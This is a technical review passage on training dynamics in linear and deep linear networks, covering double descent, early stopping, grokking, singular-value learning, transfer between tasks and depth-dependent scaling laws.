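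Changing the step sizes avoids the choice between the two minima. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that the best result comes from giving each direction its own step size, so that all directions reach their minima together. In the two-mode example, speeding up the slow mode by a factor of 218 would bring both minima to t = 1.1 and lower the total error to 0.42. Calculating the right step sizes requires knowing the teacher and the noise, so in practice one would have to tune them.

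Heckel and Yilmaz applied this idea to nonlinear networks by giving different layers different step sizes. Their theorem for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) gives only an upper bound on the test error, but this bound is also a sum of terms that fall and rise at different speeds. In a simulation, the output layer learned faster than the hidden layer and the test error fell twice. Reducing the output layer's step size removed the second descent and lowered the error. The same change also worked in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images with 20% label noise. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, they removed double descent by reducing the step size in the later half of the layers.

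Weight decay is less suitable here because it applies the same strength to every mode, and the best strength differs widely between modes. In the example, the fast mode does best with γ = 0.5, but this penalty limits the slow mode to about 2% of its final weight and gives a total error of 1.29. The slow mode does best with γ = 0.001, which gives a total error of 0.59 but hardly reduces the fast mode's overfitting.

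Pezeshki and colleagues observed a similar pattern in ResNet-18. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 1,000 epochs and averaged the results over 50 runs. With strong weight decay, the network learned without overfitting much. With intermediate weight decay, its test error fell and then rose, and with weak weight decay, it fell, rose, and fell again. The linear model produces the same three patterns, but only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because the experiment did not show which image features the network learned late.

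Stephenson and Lee measured how much label noise makes early stopping fail. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with up to 10% of the labels randomised. With clean labels, the test error fell throughout training at every width. At the standard width, stopping at the first minimum gave a higher error than training through the second descent when the noise was between 2.5% and 5%, but a lower error when it was 10%.

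Stephenson and Lee also removed the second descent in two ways. The first was to keep only the 100 strongest principal components of the images, which hold 90% of the variance. This made the network less accurate, which suggests that the weaker components contain useful information that the network learns late. The second was to replace the last layer's weights, at any point in training, with an estimate of the values they would eventually reach. The test error was then as low as with ordinary training or lower. They regard the second result as a counterexample to the idea that training time acts like model size.

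### Fitting early and generalising late

Grokking requires the slowly falling part of the test error to be absent from the training error. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, after training small networks on arithmetic tasks. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly but answered new ones badly, and much later their test accuracy rose sharply.

A shallow linear student with more weights than examples can show the same delay. Its initial weights along the frozen subspace affect the test error but not the training error, and only weight decay can remove them. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved how long this takes for gradient descent with noiseless labels. They average the training error over the examples, so the student learns each direction at a rate proportional to λ/P, and γ is P times smaller than in the earlier formulas for weight decay.

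In their simplest case, the teacher gives every input the label zero, so the student only has to unlearn its random initial weights. Each step of size η multiplies the weight along a data direction by 1 − ηλ/P − ηγ, and the weight along a frozen direction by 1 − ηγ. If the initial weights have variance σ₀², then after k steps

training error ≤ L |w(0)|² (1 − ηλ_min/P − ηγ)^(2k),

test error ≥ ½ v_min (N − P) σ₀² (1 − ηγ)^(2k),

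|w|² ≤ |w(0)|² (1 − ηγ)^(2k).

Here L is the mean squared length of the training inputs, λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XXᵀ, and v_min is the smallest variance of new inputs along any direction. The first bound shows that the student fits the data quickly even if γ is tiny. The second shows that the test error stays high for a time proportional to 1/γ, and the third shows that it eventually falls to zero. The second bound fails with probability at most 2e^(−(N−P)/32), which is about one in a trillion for N = 1,000 and P = 100.

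Suppose the inputs have variance 1/N, the initial weights have variance 1, η is 1 and γ is 0.0001. With these values of N and P, the weight along the slowest data direction shrinks by about 0.5% per step, but the frozen weights shrink by only 0.01%. On average, the training error falls below 0.01 after about 260 steps and the test error after about 22,500.

### Bounds for a general teacher

Xu and colleagues extended the result to any teacher that the student can represent. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most ε. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1/N and a small ηγ, their bounds are

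t₁ ≤ P ln(14Nσ₀²/ε) / (2ηλ_min),

t₂ ≥ ln((N − P)σ₀²/(8Nε)) / (2.02ηγ).

With the same settings as before and ε = 0.01, t₁ is at most about 1,500 steps and t₂ is at least about 12,000. Halving γ doubles the lower bound on t₂ but doesn't change the upper bound on t₁, so a weak enough penalty can make the delay arbitrarily long.

Larger initial weights make both times later. Increasing σ₀² tenfold adds about 250 steps to the bound on t₁ and 11,000 to the bound on t₂. Fewer examples lengthen the delay, mainly because the training data is quicker to fit, and adding weights has little effect. The times measured in ridge regression experiments followed all of these trends.

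For the test error to become small eventually, the general theorem requires P to be at least a constant times

B⁴ |w̄|⁴ / ε²,

where B is the maximum length of an input. This condition limits what the student can learn in the Gaussian example. A teacher with |w̄| = 1, as in the experiments, produces labels with a variance of only 1/N = 0.001. A student that always predicts zero would therefore already have a test error far below the threshold of 0.01. In these runs, the late improvement comes almost entirely from forgetting the initial weights, and the student need not have learned the rule. The theorem also covers inputs with unequal variances, for which a low test error can require real knowledge of the rule, provided it lies along high-variance directions.

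Xu and colleagues describe the delay as a change of prior, meaning the assumption built into a training method about weights the data do not determine. At first, the student fits the data while keeping its random initial weights along the frozen directions. Much later, weight decay brings it close to the minimum-norm solution, which it would have reached directly if it had started from zero weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already derived a delay proportional to 1/γ, with a less rigorous argument based on how the training and test errors depend on the size of the weights.

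Two further experiments used ReLU networks. In one, the hidden layer had 10,000 units with fixed random weights and only the output layer was trainable, so the student was still linear in its hidden features. The teacher was a single ReLU unit. Again, weaker weight decay delayed generalisation and fewer examples sped up fitting. Larger initial weights increased the test error during the delay but did little to lengthen it.

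The other experiment used a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and two trainable layers, and a teacher whose output was always zero. The fitting and generalisation times depended on weight decay, dataset size, width and initial weights in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression. So the mechanism doesn't require a linear student, but an experiment with a zero teacher can't show whether it explains the late discovery of a complicated rule. Xu and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open question. Their proof guarantees grokking only when γ is very small, and with noisy labels such a weak penalty might prevent good generalisation altogether.

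### A delay without weight decay

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a delay in linear students with no penalty at all. They studied noiseless teachers, mainly with more examples than weights, so there are no frozen directions and both errors eventually reach zero. The training error gives less weight to directions with small eigenvalues, which are also the slowest to learn. Late in training, the test error is therefore larger than the training error by a factor of about

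1/(1 − 1/√α)².

The delay is the time it takes both errors to fall by this factor. With step size η, it is approximately

log(1/(1 − 1/√α)) / (2η(1 − 1/√α)²).

For η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps with ten examples per weight, but about 71,000 with 1.1. The delay is longest near α = 1, where small eigenvalues are common. The late fall in test error depends on clean labels, because with noisy labels, long training near α = 1 would raise the error.

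Levi and colleagues attribute the sudden jump in performance to the way they measure accuracy. They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, so accuracy changes quickly when the typical error passes that threshold, even though the student doesn't change in any unusual way at that point. The zero-teacher example shows the same effect. After the student has fitted the data, its mean test error halves about every 3,500 steps. But if answers with a squared error below 0.01 count as correct, its accuracy rises from 9% soon after fitting to 23% at 10,000 steps, 56% at 20,000 and 97% at 30,000. Xu and colleagues also found a plateau in accuracy when they used such a threshold.

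Levi and colleagues found that when a model has more weights than examples, stronger weight decay shortens the delay, in agreement with the 1/γ law. Their formulas also matched the training of a network with one hidden layer of 200 units and a smooth nonlinear activation, tanh. They expected this because a wide network behaves almost like a linear model if its weights stay close to their initial values.

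*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict labels from the similarity between inputs. Adding irrelevant features to each input could lengthen the delay before test error falls.

### Do these patterns matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent and grokking rarely appear in real applications. They note that suitable regularisation usually removes double descent, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. They report that grokking occurs mostly in small arithmetic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have typically had to greatly enlarge the initial weights to produce it. Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that grokking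 often looks striking only when accuracy is plotted instead of loss.

The linear results largely support this objection. In ridge regression, a long delay needs large initial weights, weak weight decay and too few examples to determine the student's weights, and practitioners can change all three. Stephenson and Lee found no epoch-wise double descent on CIFAR-10 without added label noise. But Xu and colleagues cite reports of grokking in large language models, so it isn't confined to toy tasks. Jeffares and van der Schaar still recommend using these phenomena to test general theories of training, and cite Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-specific step sizes as a useful result of such work.

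It is also uncertain how much of the original grokking the linear account explains. Many researchers attribute grokking to feature learning. In their account, a network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, where its weights stay close to their initial values and it uses the features its random hidden layers provide. Later it enters the rich regime, where the hidden layers develop features suited to the task and the test error falls. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) lists several solvable models that connect grokking to this transition. A shallow linear student can reproduce the delay, but not by this mechanism, because it has no hidden features to improve.

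The two accounts may apply to different cases, and weight decay can play a part in both. According to Xu and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues proved that a class of nonlinear networks trained with weight decay switches sharply from the lazy to the rich regime. That proof does not guarantee a low final test error. Boursier and colleagues proved a more general two-phase pattern, in which training first fits the data and weight decay then slowly reduces the size of the weights. They did not prove that the first solution generalises badly and the second one well.

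Xu and colleagues tried to prove the full sequence for a network with one hidden layer and found it difficult even with a zero teacher. In the lazy regime each hidden unit barely changes, but many small changes can add up to a large change in the output, so the network might generalise early.

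## A deep network learning a rule with few components

A hidden layer makes the equations for the weights nonlinear, but the equations still have an exact solution for some initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found one for a linear network with one hidden layer, several outputs and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The network learns the components of its training data one at a time, strongest first. This order affects overfitting because the network can learn a rule with a few strong components before it fits most of the noise.

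### The solution for aligned weights

With several outputs, the labels form a matrix Y with one row per output. Whitened inputs satisfy XXᵀ = I, so λ = 1 in every input direction. Everything a linear network can learn from the data is then in the matrix C = YXᵀ, and gradient flow for the two layers is

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Each mode of C links an input direction q to an output direction p with a singular value ŝ, where the hat marks a value measured in the training data. Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights that already line up with these modes:

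W₁ = Σ a r qᵀ,  W₂ = Σ b p rᵀ.

The sums run over the modes, and each mode has its own direction r among the hidden units, perpendicular to all the others. The modes therefore do not interact, and each follows the equations of the two-weight network, with ŝ in place of s.  If a and b start equal, their product u, the strength of the mode in the network, obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(ŝ − u).

It follows that u/(ŝ − u), the ratio of what the network has learned to what it has still to learn, grows in proportion to e^(2ŝt/τ). Starting from a small u₀, this ratio reaches 1 at

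t = (τ/2ŝ) log(ŝ/u₀ − 1).

At this time the mode's S-shaped rise has reached half its final strength. Rising from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ/ŝ. With u₀ = 0.001, a mode with ŝ = 4 reaches half strength at 1.04τ and a mode with ŝ = 1 at 3.45τ. The training error therefore falls in steps if the singular values are far apart.

### Why random weights behave similarly

The solution assumes whitened inputs, equal a and b, and initial weights that match the singular vectors of C. Nobody starts training with such weights in practice, because finding them would require decomposing the training data first. Saxe and colleagues therefore also trained a linear network from small random weights, on 32 items with 1,000 features each. Its modes closely followed the predicted curves, with a slight delay.

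In a network with random initial weights, the modes at first share hidden units and compete for them, and training makes their directions perpendicular. If the hidden layer has fewer units than C has modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, and every other selection of modes corresponds to a saddle point.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out the alignment for large networks whose output layer starts at zero and whose first layer starts with random perpendicular directions. When the initial weights are very small, the network's singular vectors line up with those of C within a time of order τ, while the training error stays at its initial value. The singular values start to grow visibly only later. If ρ sets the scale of the initial weights, then by time t the network has learned the modes with

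ŝ > (τ/2t) log(1/ρ),

provided its hidden layer has room for them. This is the aligned solution's transition time, solved for ŝ. Martin and colleagues describe only how the network fits its training data. Predicting test error also requires a model of how the data relate to the rule.

### A teacher hidden by noise

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, supplied such a model. Their teacher is a matrix W̄ with many inputs and outputs but only a few non-zero singular values s̄. The student trains on as many examples as there are inputs, so α = 1 for the weights of each output. With random inputs this was the worst case for a shallow student, but whitened inputs have no small eigenvalues. Here the harm comes entirely from the way label noise distorts C:

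C = W̄ + noise.

The entries of the noise matrix are independent Gaussians with variance 1 divided by the number of inputs. If A is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, the singular values of this noise lie between 1 − √A and 1 + √A, by the Marchenko-Pastur law. Lampinen and Ganguli call s̄ the SNR. It compares the strength of a whole component with the noise, unlike the variance ratio used so far.

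A theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi then relates the teacher to the data in the limit of many inputs and outputs. If s̄ is at most A^(1/4), the component leaves no trace. The largest singular value of C stays at the edge of the noise, 1 + √A, and its singular vectors carry no information about the teacher's. Above this threshold, a separate singular value appears at

ŝ = √((1 + s̄²)(A + s̄²)) / s̄,

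which is always larger than s̄. The overlap O is the product of two cosines, one for the angle between the teacher's and the data's input directions and one for the angle between their output directions:

O² = [1 − A(1 + s̄²)/(s̄²(A + s̄²))] · [1 − (A + s̄²)/(s̄²(1 + s̄²))].

The inflation of ŝ and the loss of alignment have the same cause. The largest singular value of C is the maximum of pᵀCq over all unit vectors p and q. This quantity is close to s̄ when p and q are the teacher's directions, but tilting them slightly towards the noise makes it larger. The component found in the data is therefore stronger than the teacher's and points in slightly different directions.

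For A = 1 the formulas reduce to ŝ = s̄ + 1/s̄ and O = 1 − 1/s̄²:

| Teacher's s̄ | ŝ in the data | Overlap O | Half strength at (u₀ = 0.001) | Lowest possible error, 1 − O² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 2 (edge of the noise) | 0 | 1.90τ | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.77τ | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.56τ | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 1.22τ | 0.21 |
| 6 | 6.17 | 0.97 | 0.71τ | 0.05 |

Lampinen and Ganguli measure test error on noiseless labels and divide it by the variance of the teacher's outputs, so a student that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

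### Stopping between the rule and the noise

If the teacher has a single component with s̄ = 3, the student learns it at about 1.22τ and learns the strongest noise component, with ŝ = 2, at about 1.90τ. Early stopping works if training ends between these two times.

If the student has given the component a strength u and has not yet fitted other noise, its squared distance from the teacher is

u² − 2us̄O + s̄².

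This is lowest at u = s̄O = 2.67, less than the teacher's 3 because the student's directions are slightly wrong. Gradient descent passes 2.67 at about 1.42τ and continues to 3.33. For an aligned student with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, the formulas give:

| Time | Strength of the teacher's component | Strength of the strongest noise component | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0τ | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
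| 1.4τ | 2.57 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.9τ | 3.30 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 3.0τ | 3.33 | 1.98 | 6.0 |
| unlimited | 3.33 | 2.00 | about 11 |

The overshoot from 2.67 to 3.33 adds only 0.05 to the test error. Nearly all of the later increase in that error comes from the other 99 modes, which contain only noise.

Smaller initial weights separate the rule from the noise more clearly. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the interval between the two transition times, from about 0.7τ to 1.4τ. When the teacher's component reaches its best strength, the strongest noise component is at 0.02 instead of 0.26.

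A shallow student gains almost nothing from early stopping on this task. Because every λ is 1, it learns the rule and the noise at the same rate, and its lowest test error is 0.92. Weight decay has the same limitation because it shrinks every direction by the same factor. The deep student does better because it learns strong components of C faster, which helps when the rule has few components and the noise is spread over many.

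### Shrinking the singular values directly

When the teacher has several components, no single stopping time is best for all of them. Suppose one component has s̄ = 3 and another has s̄ = 1.5. By the time the student has learned much of the weaker one, the stronger one has overshot and noise is building up. In the network with 100 inputs and outputs, the lowest test error along the training path is about 0.35.

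Lampinen and Ganguli describe a method that sets each component separately and involves no gradient descent:

- Compute the singular values of C and keep only those above the edge of the noise, 1 + √A.
- Convert each remaining ŝ into the teacher's s̄ by inverting the inflation formula.
- Replace ŝ with s̄O, keep the singular vectors of C, and set all other singular values to zero.

For A = 1, the new value is √(ŝ² − 4). This gives an error of 0.31 in the example with two components, and Lampinen and Ganguli proved that the method is never worse than gradient descent with the best stopping time. But the method requires the noise variance, and it cannot correct the tilted directions, which account for all of the remaining error. For a teacher with one component, early stopping can nearly match this method because there is only one strength to estimate.

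### Network size and error bounds

To test the theory, Lampinen and Ganguli trained students with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs on teachers with one or three components. Students with aligned initial weights followed the formulas closely. Students with random initial weights learned a little later but reached almost the same lowest test error. With three hidden layers, alignment took longer, so the delay was much longer, but the lowest error again matched that of the aligned students.

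They also varied the number of hidden units. The lowest error hardly changed as long as the student had at least as many hidden units as the teacher had components. That error depends on s̄ and A, and extra hidden units mostly add capacity to fit noise, which the student has not yet fitted if training stops early.

Without early stopping, the student's size greatly affects its final error. With s̄ = 3 and 100 inputs and outputs, an aligned student with one hidden unit would end at an error of 0.26 because it can learn only the strongest mode of C, while the student with 100 hidden units ends at about 11.

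An error bound based only on a network's architecture has to hold for every task, including a teacher with s̄ below the threshold, for which even the best stopping time leaves an error of 1. The same network reaches an error of about 0.05 when s̄ = 6, so the bound must be very loose for that task. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that any tight bound has to take the structure of the task into account.

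### More examples and random labels

The number of examples affects which components the student can detect. With whitened inputs and more examples than inputs, each component's effective strength grows with the square root of the ratio of examples to inputs, and learning speeds up in proportion to that ratio. For A = 1, a component with s̄ = 0.6 is undetectable when there are as many examples as inputs. With four times as many examples as inputs, its effective strength rises to 1.2, just above the threshold. With a sixteenth as many, a component is detectable only if its s̄ is above 2.

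In Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations, the lowest test error reached during training fell steadily with more examples, but the error after unlimited training did not. They attribute this to the frozen subspace, which keeps a student with few examples from fitting noise in every direction. The lowest test error was slightly higher with Gaussian inputs than with whitened ones.

The same theory explains why structured data can be quicker to learn than random labels. Random labels with the same variance spread it over all the modes of C, so they have no strong component. For s̄ = 3 and 100 inputs and outputs, replacing the labels with random ones lowers the largest singular value from 3.33 to about 2.09, which delays the first visible drop in training error from 1.2τ to about 1.8τ. In the shallow student, a rule was easier to fit than noise because it contributed more along input directions with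 large λ. Whitened inputs remove that advantage, so here the difference comes only from the rule having few components.

### Transfer between two tasks

A student with several outputs can also learn two tasks at once, using the same inputs and hidden layer for both but separate outputs for each. Lampinen and Ganguli define the transfer benefit as the reduction in one task's lowest test error when the student learns the other task alongside it. This benefit depends on the singular values of the two teachers and on the alignment of their input directions. The output directions have no effect, so learning one task can improve performance on the other even if the two require completely different responses to the same features.

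For two teachers with one component each, a single number q, the cosine of the angle between their input directions, measures the alignment. If both components have strength s̄, the combined teacher has the singular values

s̄√(1 + q) and s̄√(1 − q).

The component with strength s̄√(1 + q) contains what the tasks share, and the other contains the difference between them.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, 50 outputs per task and s̄ = 0.8. This is below the threshold of 0.84 for each task alone, so a student can learn neither separately. Training on both together gives 100 outputs and raises the threshold to 1, but if q is above 0.56, the shared component exceeds that threshold and both tasks become partly learnable.

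Joint training can also do harm. With s̄ = 3 and q = 0.9, the shared component has a strength of 4.1, but the difference has only 0.95 and disappears in the noise. The student gains a better estimate of the shared direction but uses it for both tasks, although their true directions are 26 degrees apart. In this case the gain and the loss cancel exactly. For tasks that a student could learn separately, the formulas imply that joint training helps only if

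q > s̄²/(1 + s̄²).

At s̄ = 100, the alignment would have to exceed 0.9999. Lampinen and Ganguli found the same pattern for tasks of unequal strength. A weak task gains most from a strong, well-aligned one, while performance on a very strong task changes little, and usually for the worse.

### Exact solutions for other initial weights

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) later removed the assumption that the initial weights match the data. Their paper, *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, built on a formula that Fukumizu derived in 1998. The formula uses the products W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁, which together obey an equation with a known solution, rather than W₁ and W₂ separately. The inputs must be whitened and the layers balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ at the start, but the weights can otherwise point in almost any direction.

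The solution shows how wrong links between input and output directions develop. When the initial weights are small, these links stay close to zero throughout training, which explains why the aligned formula works so well. When the initial weights are of intermediate size, a wrong link can grow before training removes it. With large balanced initial weights, learning follows fast exponential curves instead of S-shaped ones, but the hidden layer ends with the same task-specific structure. The hidden features can therefore move well away from their random initial values even when learning is fast.

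Because the solution holds for any balanced starting point, it also covers a network that has already learned another task. Training to convergence on a new task erases the old one. The error on the old task then depends only on the squared distance between the matrices C for the two tasks, so Braun and colleagues could calculate before training began how much the network would forget.

Reversing a learned rule causes a different problem, which a shallow network does not have. In the two-weight network with a = b, the product u = a² cannot be negative, so training towards −ŝ drives both weights to zero, where they stay. In simulations, rounding errors pushed the network off this saddle point only after a long delay.

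Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the case in which one layer starts with larger weights than the other, so that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a constant c times the identity matrix. For aligned weights and whitened inputs, each mode follows the same equation as in Olmin and Lindsten's two-layer network, where c measures the imbalance. If c is large, every mode approaches its final strength at the same rate, |c|/τ. Rule and noise then grow together, as in a shallow network, so early stopping cannot separate them. But reversal learning succeeds, because the two layers cannot both reach zero.

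The layer with small initial weights learns the structure of the task, while the layer with larger initial weights hardly changes. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new feature of one item. The networks extended the feature to related items if the layers were balanced or the output layer started with larger weights, and in these cases the input layer had learned the hierarchy. They did not extend it if the input layer started with larger weights.

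### Accuracy that rises, falls and recovers

Learning strong components first can temporarily lower a network's accuracy on its training examples without increasing its squared error on them. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) reports this effect in many linear networks with two or more layers and initial weights close to zero. The share of training examples classified correctly rose early, fell sharply and recovered much later.

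The network assigns an example to the class with the largest output, so only the relative sizes of its outputs matter. With one wide hidden layer and tiny random weights, the average strength of each mode early in training is proportional to

sinh(2ŝt/τ).

At first this is close to 2ŝt/τ, so the modes are in the right proportions and the network classifies as well as it would if it fitted C exactly. Its outputs are still so small that the training error has hardly changed. The strongest modes then outgrow the others. For modes with ŝ = 2 and ŝ = 1, the ratio between them starts at 2 and reaches 55 by time 2τ. If classification depends on the weaker modes, accuracy falls and recovers only when those modes grow to full size.

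Gusev and colleagues studied a network that learns to map each of p symbols to a random symbol from the same set. Some outputs occur more often than others, and an output that occurs n times has a singular value of √n. They proved that, in the limit of vanishing initial weights and then large p, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and eventually returns to 100%, provided the hidden layer has more than about 0.63p units. If every output occurs exactly once, all singular values are equal and accuracy never falls. A network with a single layer of weights can't show a large dip in accuracy if its final solution classifies nearly all the training examples correctly.

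High accuracy early in training therefore doesn't mean that the network has fitted its labels, and a later fall need not be overfitting. In Gusev and colleagues' experiments, some networks with a narrow hidden layer never regained their early accuracy, although their squared error was much lower by the end. They proved that the rise and fall in accuracy can occur in networks with three or more layers of weights and random initial values, but whether the same network must recover remains open.

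## What depth and small initial weights change

A network with several outputs learns strong components of the training data before weak ones, so early stopping can end training after it has learned the strong components but before it learns the weak ones. A network with one output has only one such component, because yXᵀ is a single row. Whether depth affects its test error depends on how the layers are connected. In a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, depth changes the speed of learning but has little effect on the final error, as long as the initial weights are small. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own hidden units, depth and small initial weights lead to a different solution, which can have a much lower test error.

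### A deep network reduced to N + 1 numbers

Advani and Saxe studied a fully connected network with D layers of weights and one output. When the initial weights are small, training soon brings every layer close to rank one, so that it passes on a single direction. The journal version of their paper takes this as the starting form. The first layer has the weights z in the basis of eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and each of the D − 1 layers above it multiplies the signal by the same number d. With u = d^(D−1), the weight vector of the whole network is uz. A network that starts in this form keeps it, and gradient flow becomes

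τ du/dt = (D − 1) u^((2D−4)/(D−1)) (s̃zᵀ − uzΛzᵀ),

τ dz/dt = u(s̃ − uzΛ).

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ, and s̃ is yXᵀ in the same basis, with one component λz̄ + √λ ε̃ per mode. The reduced equations have N + 1 variables, whereas the full network has on the order of N²D weights. They apply even when the inputs are not whitened, unlike the exact solution for several outputs. In simulations at several depths, full gradient descent from small random weights closely followed the reduced equations.

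The shallow student obeys τ dz/dt = s̃ − zΛ. To compare the two, consider the deep network's weight along one mode, which changes as

τ d(uz)/dt = u²(s̃ − λuz) + τz du/dt.

The term u²(s̃ − λuz) is the shallow equation multiplied by u². The other term stretches the whole weight vector without changing its direction. At the start u and z are both small, so the weights barely change and the error stays on a plateau. Once u has grown, the modes settle in the same order as in a shallow network, those with small eigenvalues last. Advani and Saxe therefore expect early stopping to work about as well in the deep network as in the shallow one.

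### The same solution, with one exception

The end point is also the same. Each gradient step changes the first layer by weighted sums of the training inputs, so a network that starts near zero ends with a weight vector that is very nearly a weighted sum of inputs. If α is below 1, the only such vector that fits all the labels is the minimum-norm solution. If α is above 1, the training error has only one minimum anyway. So at any depth, the error still peaks at α = 1 and the same formulas apply on both sides of the peak, provided the initial weights are tiny and training runs to convergence.

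Initial weights of moderate size affect the final weights along the frozen directions. The components of z along these directions never change, but the network's weights are uz, so they grow with u. Suppose a network with three layers starts with d = 0.1 and z of length 0.1, and ends with a weight vector of length about 1. During training, u rises from 0.01 to about 1, so the weights along the frozen directions grow a hundredfold even though no example has a component along them. A shallow student with the same initial weight vector would not have changed these weights. If the initial directions are random, the weights along the frozen directions end up contributing about 0.01(1 − α) of the squared length of the final weight vector.

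Starting with weights a tenth as large would cut that share by a factor of a hundred but lengthen the plateau. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) derives how long a network's weights take to move away from zero. If every layer has initial weights of scale s, the time grows like log(1/s) with two layers and like s^(−(D−2)) with D layers, for D of three or more. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount of time with two layers, but multiplies the time by ten with three and by a hundred with four.

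A shallow student can start from zero weights without slowing its training or raising its test error, but a deep one has to accept either slower training or higher test error when data are scarce. Advani and Saxe suggest that this may explain why some ways of initialising nonlinear networks give fast training but worse generalisation.

### When depth speeds up training

After the plateau, depth can be an advantage. Watanabe and colleagues analysed this for noiseless labels and an unlimited supply of data, so the student cannot overfit and only its speed is at issue. The input variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−a), and the teacher's weight to i^(−b). A single number,

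p = (a + 2b − 1)/a,

measures how easy the task is. When p is small, much of the rule lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

They proved that after the plateau the error shrinks as a power of the training time, with the exponent

pD/(1 + p(D − 1)) if p < 1, and p if p > 1.

Depth therefore helps on difficult tasks and makes no difference to the exponent on easy ones. For a task with p = 0.4:

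| Layers of weights | Exponent | Factor by which training time must grow to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 320 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 24 |

Depth affects the speed of learning through the factor u² in the reduced equations. If we define a rescaled time T that advances at the rate u², the error falls like T^(−p) at every depth, and depth changes only how fast T advances. In a network with balanced layers, u² equals |w|^(2(D−1)/D), where |w| is the length of the whole weight vector. If p is below 1, most of the teacher's length comes from its many weak directions, so |w|² keeps growing like T^(1−p) while the student learns them, and T advances faster. If p is above 1, the length levels off early, and T then advances at a constant rate. At p = 1, depth adds only a logarithmic factor.

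Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted in 2025 that the exponent would be the same at all depths. According to Watanabe and colleagues, that analysis applied a relation derived for two layers to deeper networks, where it does not hold. Depth's effect on the exponent can be hard to see in practice, because with a finite number of inputs the power law lasts only until the student reaches the weakest direction, and the fitted exponents approached the theoretical ones more slowly in deeper networks. Still, linear networks with more layers learned faster on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M images, with p of about 0.48. ReLU networks showed a similar but weaker trend, in which depth helped at p = 0.6 but gave no consistent benefit at p = 1.4.

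Faster training does not protect against noise. On a fixed dataset with noisy labels, u² multiplies both the rule and the noise in s̃, so a deep network would also fit the harmful, poorly covered directions sooner.

### Inputs with one strong direction

The theory so far does not show how the shape of the data affects a deep network's path during training and its final error. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, answered both questions for two-layer networks and inputs with a simple kind of unequal variance. The inputs have variance 1 + h along one strong direction and 1 along all the others. The labels have no noise, and the teacher's weight vector has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the strong direction.

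Starting from tiny values, the network's weights first grow along the correlation between inputs and labels, which leans towards the strong direction, and then turn towards the teacher. In one simulation, h is 20 and cos θ is 0.3. The formulas imply that by the end of the first phase the network has learned essentially all of the teacher's weight along the strong direction but only about 5% of the rest, and that the error has fallen by about 70%. The second phase is slower because the inputs vary much less along the remaining direction. There is no second phase if h is zero or if the teacher lies exactly along the strong direction or at right angles to it.

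Width also affects how soon a network moves in the right direction. In the many-output networks of Martin and colleagues, whose output layer starts at zero, the first movement is C multiplied by RRᵀ, where the columns of R are the random directions of the first layer. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, RRᵀ can be the identity matrix, and in that case the direction is right from the first step. A narrower layer covers only part of the input space, so its directions have to change during training.

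For the final test error with α below 1, Watanabe and colleagues used the fact that the two-layer network ends at the minimum-norm solution. In the limit of many inputs and examples, the error is

(1 − α)[sin²θ + cos²θ (1 + h)/(1 + αh)²].

With equal variances and one example for every three weights, two thirds of the label variance remains unexplained. A strong direction with h = 20 reduces this to 1.1% if the teacher lies along it and to 9% if the angle between them is 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, the strong direction does not help. The formula matched simulations with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units. But a shallow student that starts from zero weights reaches the same solution, so the improvement comes entirely from the data.

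### One gradient step

A deep network might still learn something useful in its hidden layers that its final solution does not reveal. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*. They trained a very wide network with random initial weights for a single gradient step, then fitted a new output layer to the activity of one hidden layer, using weight decay. They scaled the network so that one step changes the hidden features noticeably even at infinite width.

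What the new output can learn depends only on how similar the hidden layer makes any two examples. Before the step, these similarities form the matrix K = XᵀX, the same as for the raw inputs. After a step of size η, layer ℓ has

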